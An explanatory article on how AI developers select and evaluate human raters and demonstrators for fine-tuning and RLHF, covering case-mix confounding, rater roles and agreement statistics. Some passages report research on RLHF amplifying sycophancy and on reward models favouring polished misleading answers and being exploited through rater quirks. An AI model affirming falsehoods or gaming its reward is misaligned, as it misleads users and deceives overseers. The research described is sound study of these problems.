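# Deciding which human experts an AI should imitate or take feedback from

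## What makes a good expert hard to identify

Developers train AI models partly on example answers that people write and partly on people's judgments about which of a model's own answers are better. They have to choose these people but can't see their skill directly. They can see only results, which depend on the work each person was given as well as on the person who did it. This choice now extends well into the professions. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models.

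### Two ways people shape a model

In imitation learning, a developer collects demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses, and trains a model to produce such responses. For example, a freelancer might ask whether a home office lowers her tax bill, and a tax adviser, called the demonstrator, writes a careful answer. The developer adds it to thousands of others and trains the model on them until it is likely to give similar answers. For language models, developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

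When a model learns from feedback, people judge what it writes. For example, the model drafts two emails apologising for a late parcel, and a rater (a person who compares, scores or criticises outputs) picks the one she would rather receive. Training produces too many drafts for people to rate them all, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. Given a request and a response, the reward model gives a higher score to responses that raters would probably prefer. The developer then trains the original model to write responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

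The standard pipeline in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both methods. It starts with imitation, then trains a reward model and optimises the AI against it, usually with a penalty that keeps the AI close to its starting point. Production teams repeat these steps. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some newer methods skip the separate reward model. These methods still learn from people's preferences.

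Experts' errors pass into the model whether it imitates them or takes their feedback. Imitation training measures success by closeness to the demonstration, so if a tax adviser misremembers a threshold, the model is trained to repeat the wrong figure. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives two examples of tasks where past expert decisions are often mistaken, predicting whether a job candidate will succeed and predicting whether a child is at risk of maltreatment.

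With a reward model, the error can also grow on the way. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that raters prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Raters might mildly prefer a reply that agrees with a user's false statement, choosing it 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the agreeing reply needs a reward higher than the alternative's by ln(60/40), about 0.41. Idealised optimisation then multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the model initially gave the two replies equally often, it ends up agreeing with the falsehood 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

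Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out this mechanism and looked for it in practice (sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes at the expense of the truth). For each question containing a user's error, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply from ever larger batches made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The experiment tested reward models and not the raters behind them, so the link to human bias is partly theoretical. Some direct support comes from an earlier analysis of human preference data, cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), in which replies that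 matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

### Two raters compared

A developer looking for good raters will naturally start with their track records. The two records below each cover 100 items with known answers.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |
| Rater B | 20 of 20 (100%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

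A's overall score is twelve points higher than B's, even though B was more accurate on both easy and hard items. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the overall score is an average of a person's accuracy on easy and hard items, weighted by the share of each that the person happened to get. Easy items made up 80% of A's set but only 20% of B's. With equal shares, A would score (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5% and B would score (100 + 70)/2 = 85%.

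B is ahead on both easy and hard items, so B stays ahead whatever the weights, though the size of the lead varies (6 points on A's mix of items, 9 on B's). If A were better on the easy items and B on the hard ones, the weights would determine who came out ahead, and it would be sensible to match them to the work that the developer needs done. The raw score can put A ahead even when the imbalance is smaller than in the table. With A's record unchanged, B falls behind on the raw score once hard items make up more than 40% of B's work.

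The developer wants to know each rater's latent quality, meaning their real skill at the task, which nobody can observe directly and which has to be inferred from results. The two raters' records differ in case mix, the make-up of the items each person handled, especially how difficult they were. Case mix is therefore a confounder, a third factor related both to who judged an item and to whether the judgment was right, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the person.

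The repair was easy here because somebody had marked every item as easy or hard. Real records seldom come so well labelled. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a set of guidelines for research on joint replacements, makes the point about hospitals: a statistical model can correct for case mix if researchers know and record every factor that predicts the result, which they rarely do, so some confounding probably survives the correction. (Risk adjustment, the formal version of the reweighting above, inherits this limit.)

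### Why the case mix is rarely even

In most workplaces, people decide who gets which cases, and they have good reasons to assign them unevenly. Even a long record may therefore not balance the mix of cases each expert handles, as a long enough one would if cases were assigned at random.

Good experts are hard to identify partly because hard cases go to whoever has the best reputation. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients*, a US health agency's summary of research on heart surgery in New York State, covers more than 50,000 bypass patients and 189 surgeons. Sicker patients tended to have better surgeons, even within the same hospital. The researchers rated each surgeon by dividing the number of deaths among their patients by the number expected given how ill those patients were. For every 10 percentage points of extra risk a patient carried, the surgeon's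 ratio was 0.034 lower. This difference is small, and the patients' risk and the surgeons' ratios both depend on the same kind of risk estimate. If that estimate overstates the danger to the sickest patients, the surgeons who treat them will look better than they are. The researchers called for more work on the cause.

In hernia surgery, too, more experienced surgeons tend to get harder cases. *Does surgeon volume matter in the outcome of endoscopic inguinal hernia repair?* found that 16.0% of the patients of busier surgeons (25 or more of these operations a year) were in the higher-risk classes of a standard fitness scale, compared with 10.9% of the patients of less busy surgeons. The busier surgeons also repaired more of the large defects.

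AI developers sort work in the same way, often on purpose. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, sent every controversial, toxic or adversarial prompt to specially trained annotators at one institute, NASK, and gave outside contractors only neutral ones. This protects people and probably improves the data, but a raw accuracy score would compare NASK's staff on the worst prompts with contractors on recipes and office emails. Reward schemes can have the same effect less deliberately. *Avatar V* (2026), which presents a video-generation system, keeps a leaderboard of more than 100 freelance annotators and gives the top performers first pick of better-paid tasks. If those tasks are also harder, as seems likely, annotators who do well on easy work will move on to harder work, which will lower their raw scores.

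People also choose their own work. Chang and Obermeyer (2020), in *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, studied an emergency department where doctors pick their next patient from a screen that displays age, urgency and complaint. Across nearly 295,000 visits, the 62 doctors differed measurably in the age, urgency and other illnesses of the patients they took. Between midnight and 7 am, when a single doctor has to see everyone, the differences were no longer statistically significant, though the test was also weaker because night visits made up only about a seventh of the data. Adjusting for the doctors' preferences moved 48 of the 62 into a different fifth of a ranking by charges, a measure of how intensively doctors treat. This ranking doesn't identify the good doctors, but it shows how much self-selection can distort comparisons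 between them.

Paid annotators have similar freedom. *PLLuM*'s annotators could discard samples that were ambiguous, slow to judge or beyond their knowledge, up to 5% in rating tasks and 40% in ranking tasks. With a 40% allowance, someone with Rater A's skill could raise their score on a batch of 60 easy and 40 hard items from 81% to 95% by discarding the hard ones.

When people choose their own tasks, the more skilled do not always take the harder ones. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared how many tasks crowd workers answered with how often they were right. In two of four public datasets the correlation was about −0.38, partly because some of the most prolific workers were no more accurate than a coin toss. In the other two it was close to zero. So a developer cannot correct for the bias from task choice by assuming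 it always runs in the same direction, and a long record does not prove skill.

The confounding can damage the reward model as well as the ranking of raters. Many preference datasets come from users who write their own prompts and then judge the replies. A doctor, for example, might ask about niche topics and like replies full of medical terms, while a layperson would do neither. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated an extreme version, in which raters who cared about helpfulness saw only one type of prompt and raters who cared about harmlessness saw only another. The reward models did well on new examples of the familiar pairings, but their accuracy fell to just under 55% on swapped pairings, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy recovered as the training data mixed the pairings. The paper recommends allocating prompts and responses at random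 where possible. This is easier for AI developers than for hospitals, since few heart patients would accept random assignment.

A lottery cannot be added to records that already exist, and analysis can recover only so much from them. A college adviser may notice that a student is exhausted and act on it, though the records don't include exhaustion. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) proves that data on recorded circumstances, actions and results cannot, on their own, establish whether such an adviser is targeting help expertly, because two causal stories, one with expertise and one without, can produce exactly the same data. It proposes finding out how the people in question actually decide.

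Case mix does not always dominate. *Hospital variation in surgical outcomes for gastric cancer* compared 41 hospitals and found that adjusting for patients and treatment left the estimated outcomes essentially unchanged, probably because differences in patient characteristics cancelled out within each hospital. This is limited reassurance for a developer who selects individual raters, because differences in the patients each surgeon treats disappear from a hospital's total but still affect comparisons between individuals.

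### Outcomes, answer keys, or neither

How much a developer can do about all this depends on what there is to check people against.

Some decisions can later be checked against a result, such as whether the patient recovers, the code passes its tests or the forecast comes true. These results are valuable because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Shapira and colleagues make a related distinction between rewards from a test or proof checker, where a bias towards wrong answers means that someone specified the check badly, and rewards learned from preferences, where the bias reflects the people who gave them. But a result is only indirect evidence of how good a decision was. A doctor can prescribe the right drug and lose the patient to a rare reaction. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, argues that scoring people by outcomes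 is defensible only under strong assumptions, for instance that they had enough information to learn the true odds.

Other settings have an answer key. *PLLuM*'s annotators first judged 100 samples with known labels, and only those who agreed closely enough with the experts went on to live work. If everyone answers the same questions, the case-mix problem largely goes away. The weakness is that experts wrote the key, and somebody had to choose those experts. For decisions on insurance claims, the same study of decision assessment found no ready-made key, and warned that building one would be costly and that the result would depend on which experts were asked.

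*A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2025) observes that in many important settings nobody can tell how accurate experts are, because the correct answers to their cases never become known. The usual substitute is to have other experts review the work, but *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?* (Geva and Saar-Tsechansky, 2021) describes this as prohibitively expensive in many of the places that need it. When several raters have judged the same items, statistical models can estimate the right answers and each rater's accuracy together. But ordinary business records often hold only one expert's decision per case, with nothing to compare it to.

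A developer first needs to decide whether the experts will supply work to imitate or feedback, since a person worth copying is not necessarily a good judge of other people's work. The developer then needs to work out what kind of check is available, how to make the experts' records comparable, and how many cases a fair comparison takes. Those answers are needed before deciding whether to keep the top few experts or learn from everyone, and how to check and pay people who know they are being scored.

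## Deciding what the chosen people are there to supply

Rater B could be judged better than Rater A because every item in their records had a known answer. Many questions that developers put to raters have no known answer, or have different answers depending on what the developer wants to learn. Calling one rater better means little until developers decide what they want to learn. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater can have and argues that developers often confuse them.

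### Extension, evidence and authority

In Coyne's first role, extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output themselves. A good rater is therefore someone who answers as the designers would, and designers who dislike an answer can overrule it because their own view was the target. OpenAI's researchers took this approach openly with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences.

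When raters supply evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. So when raters disagree with the designers, the designers have a reason to change their minds.

Raters with authority get to decide, and their answers count because of who they are, much as a vote counts whether or not the voter is well informed. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator doesn't have this authority. It requires a group that is a random or representative sample of the public, and a developer who agrees to be bound by the group's decisions.

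The roles require different people and different tests. One common test is the gold question, a task with a known answer mixed in with ordinary work.

| Role | Whom to pick | Are gold questions fair? | Is agreement between raters a fair test? | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Yes, with the designers' answers as the key | Yes | Majority answer |
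| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Yes, if the key is better than the designers' opinion | Yes, if raters judge independently | Usually the majority answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Only to catch inattention | No | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Only to catch inattention | No | A rule people can accept as fair, often a majority vote |

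Majority votes work well for factual questions because independent errors tend to cancel out. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. But a majority label loses information about a community's views. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, labeling it "offensive" leaves out the 40% who don't.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take for a bad back, and it gives a daily maximum without suggesting that he see a doctor. The developer asks raters whether the answer is harmful.

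Under extension, the raters have to decide whether the answer breaks the company's policy on medical advice. A generalist who knows the policy well could do this better than a senior doctor who finds it fussy. The designers can test both on cases they have already decided, and take the majority answer.

If the developer wants evidence, the question is whether following the advice would harm the man. Pharmacists and doctors are now the people to ask, and the designers' own opinions are a poor standard for judging the AI's answers. Going with the majority is a sensible default, though one pharmacist who notices that the dose is unsafe for a heavy drinker may be right when two colleagues missed it.

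People can also be chosen to supply the authority to decide a question, such as how much risk a chatbot should take to give adults a straight answer. A random sample of the public would vote on it, and a doctor's vote would count the same as anyone else's. Testing the voters against the designers' answers, or removing those who disagreed with the rest, would rig the result.

Coyne chooses a role by asking what would make an answer correct. Questions about medication doses call for evidence about facts, and questions about offensiveness call for evidence about community standards. A chatbot's tone is mostly for the company to decide, so extension fits. Whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy calls for authority. One output can raise several of these questions, so Coyne recommends splitting the rating task and giving each part its own raters and rules. This costs more,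 and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts.

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. For example, a representative panel stops being representative if the developer drops members for disagreeing with staff. Vague instructions can also lead raters to judge by different standards. When asked whether an output is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one rater may apply company policy while another goes by what most people would think. Coyne suggests this partly explains why raters often agree so little.

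Demonstrators have roles too. A tax adviser's sample answer is evidence about tax law, while a copywriter's may only illustrate the house style.

### How an outsider can recognise an expert

A developer who wants evidence about a fact has to find people who know it, but often doesn't know the subject. The philosophy paper *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines this problem through a novice who has no confident opinion and faces two experts who disagree. It discusses five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

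The novice can listen to the experts' arguments but can't check many of the premises, because that takes specialist knowledge. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how the debate goes, since an expert who rebuts every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. But a quick, smooth reply may only show that the speaker is good at debating.

Another approach is to count how many other experts agree with each side. The main objection is that they may not have reached their views independently. Write $X$ and $Y$ for two experts' endorsements of a claim $H$. Once the novice has taken $X$ into account, hearing $Y$ should multiply the odds on $H$ by

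$$\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If both experts are right 80% of the time and judge independently, the first endorsement raises the novice's confidence from 50% to 80%, and the second raises it to 94%. If the second expert only repeats the first, confidence stays at 80%. In Goldman's example, a guru's slavish followers add nothing to the case for the guru's beliefs, however many there are. Raters who settle hard cases in a shared chat room have a milder form of this problem.

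Goldman points out that credentials and appraisals by other experts also rest on agreement, though they look more objective. A certifying body passes candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs it considers fundamental. If the whole field is mistaken, its certificates are poor evidence of expertise. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

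Outsiders can often discover experts' interests and biases more easily. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with drug-company sponsors. Such evidence doesn't help much in choosing between two experts who both have something to gain. It also misses biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

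Goldman considers track records potentially the best evidence of expertise. A novice who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the day an astronomer named, and people who couldn't have chosen a treatment can see whether the patient recovers. Experts who have proved themselves this way also lend credibility to the people they train or recommend. The objection is that novices can rarely get the records; a juror, for instance, can't research the expert witnesses. Developers are better placed because they can set tests and keep records themselves, but they still have to allow for some experts taking harder cases than others.

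### When disagreement is a mistake

If two pharmacists give different maximum doses for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong. But two people who disagree about whether a chatbot should swear may each be reporting a considered view. Real disagreements are often harder to classify as mistakes or differences of opinion, even in medicine.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether AI replies to health questions met set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. In a subset that other physicians had classified by type of uncertainty, they split on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was unsettled and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. A developer might therefore do better to add the missing details to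 the questions than to replace the physicians, though the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Differences between doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, but that figure reflects how lenient each doctor was overall. Two doctors could both pass 77% of replies and differ greatly in how often they passed the right ones, so the low figure doesn't show that it hardly matters which doctors a developer hires.

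Raters may not have settled views on questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the data behind RLHF often fail to capture genuine preferences. They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and picks a number because the task requires one. A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot, which can change with the wording. A measurement artifact arises when, for example, a rater misreads the reply or the scale. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, gives a developer good reason to treat a disagreement as a difference of values and preserve it.

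Ghafouri and colleagues tried to tell the types apart by comparing the scores each person gave to the same or similar material. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators in the United States score how harmful English-language prompts are. They counted a gap of 15 points or more on the roughly 100-point scales as inconsistent. In *PluriHarms*, 36% of similar pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports 20% in one count and 55% in another that covers far more pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

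They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The labels depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange. The counts don't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases.

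In the harm data, they also compared scores for three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Another pair matches less closely. Its first prompt asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and its second asks for detailed steps, so some raters may have noticed a real difference.

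The study also proposes an inconsistency ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$, such as self-harm:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

The random sets contain as many scores as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators averaged below 1. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

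If the ratio measures unreliability, careless raters are making harmful prompts look safer. But careful raters may also have high ratios. If one prompt about self-harm asks how to support a friend and another asks for methods, scores of 5 and 95 would be sensible, yet they would raise the ratio. A rater who gave 90 to every prompt about self-harm would have a lower ratio and a higher average harm score, so judging by topic could produce some of the correlation. Asking raters the same question twice is a cleaner test of reliability.

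Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, five-person panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. It isn't clear how they got 18.6% from these counts, so the effect of filtering alone may be smaller.

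They argue that simple inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Removing careless raters without removing minorities

Many developers and researchers discard raters who disagree too often with the rest. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that this silences minority views, particularly on toxicity and safety, and that a high agreement score may only show that the dissenters were removed.

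In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on two datasets: safety ratings and crowd workers' opinions about their jobs. Everyone had answered every question, and earlier quality checks had identified "spam" annotators, whose answers were careless or dishonest. The team ran three standard filters that score people on their answers alone. Removing the few per cent of annotators the filters rated worst did little harm and sometimes helped. When more than about 5% were removed, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine annotators.

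These filters work best against random clicking, but real spammers turned out to behave differently. Most answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always clicks "No" can agree with the majority quite often, while a thoughtful dissenter gets a low score.

Keeping every annotator isn't a good solution either. The earlier checks had labelled 15% of annotators as spam in one dataset (19 of 123) and 19% in the other (40 of 207). A developer who treated all disagreement as legitimate would count these annotators' answers as opinions.

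A statistical model can help by detecting disagreement that follows group lines. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered most of a minority group's true labels, while standard methods recovered fewer of them as the groups' views diverged. NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because some items had too few minority raters to distinguish a shared view from spam.

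Fleisig and colleagues recommend also judging raters by evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as the time they spend on each task and their answers to unambiguous questions. A developer polling the public on whether chatbots should swear could then drop someone who approves a blank reply without dropping someone who is merely outvoted. For questions about paracetamol doses, the developer should drop a rater who keeps getting the maximum dose wrong, however sincere they are.

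## How AI developers pick raters and demonstrators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes four tests that OpenAI's researchers used when hiring people to train InstructGPT. They gave the tests to freelancers from Upwork and from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Customers wanted things like advertisements, book recommendations and rap lyrics, for which the researchers had no answer key, so they based one on their own opinions.

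| Test | What candidates did | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting sensitive text | Flagged text likely to upset people, such as toxic, sexual or violent passages | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Ranking | Ranked several model answers to the same request by overall quality | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Writing | Answered a few sensitive requests that needed tact | Average mark of 6 out of 7 from the researchers |
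| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive text | None |

The company used the self-assessment in place of hiring by demographic group, which it couldn't legally do. The researchers treated the cut-offs as flexible and used their judgment to make the final choice. The team of about 40 people worked as both demonstrators and raters.

The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, to see whether the model pleased people who hadn't trained it. The original raters, who had passed two tests of agreement with staff, agreed with each other less often than the untested ones did (72.6% of the time versus 77.3%). The ranges given by the published margins (±1.5 and ±1.3 points) don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The tests may have favoured people with a wider range of sensitivities,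 who would disagree more.

### Agreement with the developer's staff

OpenAI had used agreement with its staff to select raters before, in a project on summarising Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a paid training period in which new raters compared summaries. For some comparisons, they saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, immediately after making their own choice. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, but it published neither threshold. It continued to check their work and fired the weakest.

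On one fixed type of comparison, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Raters can hardly agree with researchers much more often than researchers agree with each other. When researchers discussed comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of their earlier disagreement must have come from one of them missing something, though people may also give way to each other in discussion.

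Meta used a similar test for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates had to match the answers of Meta's team members on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%) about the quality of replies. This pass mark is higher than OpenAI's 75%, but that doesn't necessarily make the test stricter, because a developer can choose questions on which everyone agrees.

Choosing raters by how often they agree with staff selects people who think like the staff. This suits raters who are meant to extend the staff's own judgment, but on matters of fact it can exclude the best candidate. Suppose a medical screening test has 20 questions and the staff have the wrong answer to six. A pharmacist who answers every question correctly scores 70% and misses a 75% cut-off, while someone who gives the same answers as the staff, including the six wrong ones, scores 100%.

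The staff's standard can also change. During InstructGPT's training, raters prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluations they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. A candidate who matched the first standard perfectly could fail a test based on the second.

A developer who relies on one group of raters also has trouble finding out that they were a poor choice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people, possibly by exploiting quirks in how they work. OpenAI's untested group for InstructGPT was a partial remedy. Its members had supplied no training data, but they came from the same vendors as the raters who had.

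### Tests of writing

Anthropic's researchers selected raters by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) recruited mainly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, and writing was easier to check. They read conversations by the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and assessed them for sophistication and variety. They invited the workers who did well to stay for the rest of the project.

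The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they considered poor. They suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons behind this figure were unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Nobody compared the good writers with bad ones, so the project can't show whether writing skill predicts judgment.

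The reward model trained on these workers' choices still picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. People in another laboratory's test averaged 75%. Training on tens of thousands of choices averages out independent mistakes, but not those that most raters share. Anthropic's workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. In its three most confident errors on the separate set, the reward model rated a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. A writing test would not screen out raters who make that mistake, and might favour them.

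Writing tests make more sense for demonstrators, whose sentences the model will learn to reproduce. Meta's first test for *Llama 2* covered grammar, reading comprehension and style. Candidates needed 90% on grammar and an average score of 4 on the other two parts. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates needed 80% agreement with Meta's criteria and 4 out of 5 for their written answers. In the last test, candidates answered at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average above 4. Because they chose the prompts, they could avoid subjects they knew little about. The test therefore measures how well people write about subjects they know, and their answers will be worse if a developer later assigns prompts freely.

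Meta also found that it needed demonstrators less than it had expected. Its staff compared 180 human-written answers with answers from a model trained on such examples, and the model's answers were often as good. The company stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and shifted its effort to having raters compare answers, collecting more than a million comparisons.

Even a well-designed entrance test assesses only the work that candidates do on the day. Passing a grammar test, for example, doesn't show that someone can handle the chemistry questions they are later assigned. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Dissatisfied workers may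 have been more likely to answer a union's survey, which would inflate these figures.

### Credentials

Developers now need judgments on code, science, law and medicine, and they increasingly look for people with formal qualifications. Nvidia's public datasets show the change. About 200 annotators in the United States rated answers for the first, *HelpSteer* (2023). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for software, and fluency for languages other than English. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Pay can exceed $150 an hour, ten times the median in the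 union survey.

To write tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI does real tasks from 44 occupations, applicants needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants, and the average expert had 14 years of experience. The experts supplied realistic assignments and finished work, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and design files. Other professionals from the same occupations then compared AI work with human work without being told which was which.

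A credential shows that someone has completed training, or that employers have trusted them with the work before. Credentialed experts can also give a developer material that outsiders couldn't invent, such as a brief with the ambiguities that a practising lawyer expects. But a credential doesn't distinguish the good members of a profession from the mediocre ones, and management experience may be a poor predictor of how carefully someone will compare two spreadsheets. A developer that applies several filters in a row also can't tell which ones helped. OpenAI could have found out by having a few rejected applicants grade the same work, much as it did with the untested raters for InstructGPT.

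HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, offers one check on whether narrower credentials help. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that they covered 26 specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether the physicians disagreed less when grading within their own specialty and found no effect. The test was weak because the data didn't list specialties, so they had an AI model classify the cases and inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded most often. Despite the result, a cardiologist may still be better at judging advice about heart drugs.

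### Agreement between raters

Developers also compare raters with each other, which requires neither an answer key nor the staff's time. The published rates below are surprisingly similar.

| Project | People compared | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Choosing between two summaries | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Choosing between two summaries | 77% |
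| Ouyang and colleagues | Tested raters with each other | Comparing answers to customers' requests | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Untested raters with each other | Comparing answers to customers' requests | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers with researchers | Choosing between two chat replies | About 63% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals with each other | Comparing pieces of professional work | 70.8% |
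| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians with each other | Deciding whether a health reply meets a criterion | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases |

Agreement rates from different tasks are hard to compare, because guessing alone produces a lot of agreement, and how much depends on the task. The rates therefore don't show that professionals with 14 years' experience are no better than freelancers. Two people who guess between two summaries will agree half the time. GDPval's measure gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other a winner, so two graders who picked win, tie and loss at random would score 56%. HealthBench's physicians passed 77% of replies, and two physicians who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2$).

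Agreement also depends on the cases being graded. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement on breast biopsies overall but only 48% on one type of borderline case. In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, agreement may therefore fall even if the graders are just as good, and a developer who mistakes this for carelessness will dismiss good graders.

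A developer can also raise agreement by discarding ratings that disagree. In HelpSteer3, three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than 2 points. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements most.

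The filter could account for much of that figure. Suppose three people rated every pair by rolling a die, with one face for each point on the scale. Their ratings would fall within 2 points of each other on 60 of the 216 possible rolls, or 28% of pairs, and weighted kappa for those pairs would be about 0.8. Nvidia's raters surely did better than chance, but measuring how much better would require their agreement before filtering. The filter may also explain why kappa was nearly the same for science raters, who needed degrees (0.894), and general raters, who didn't (0.896).

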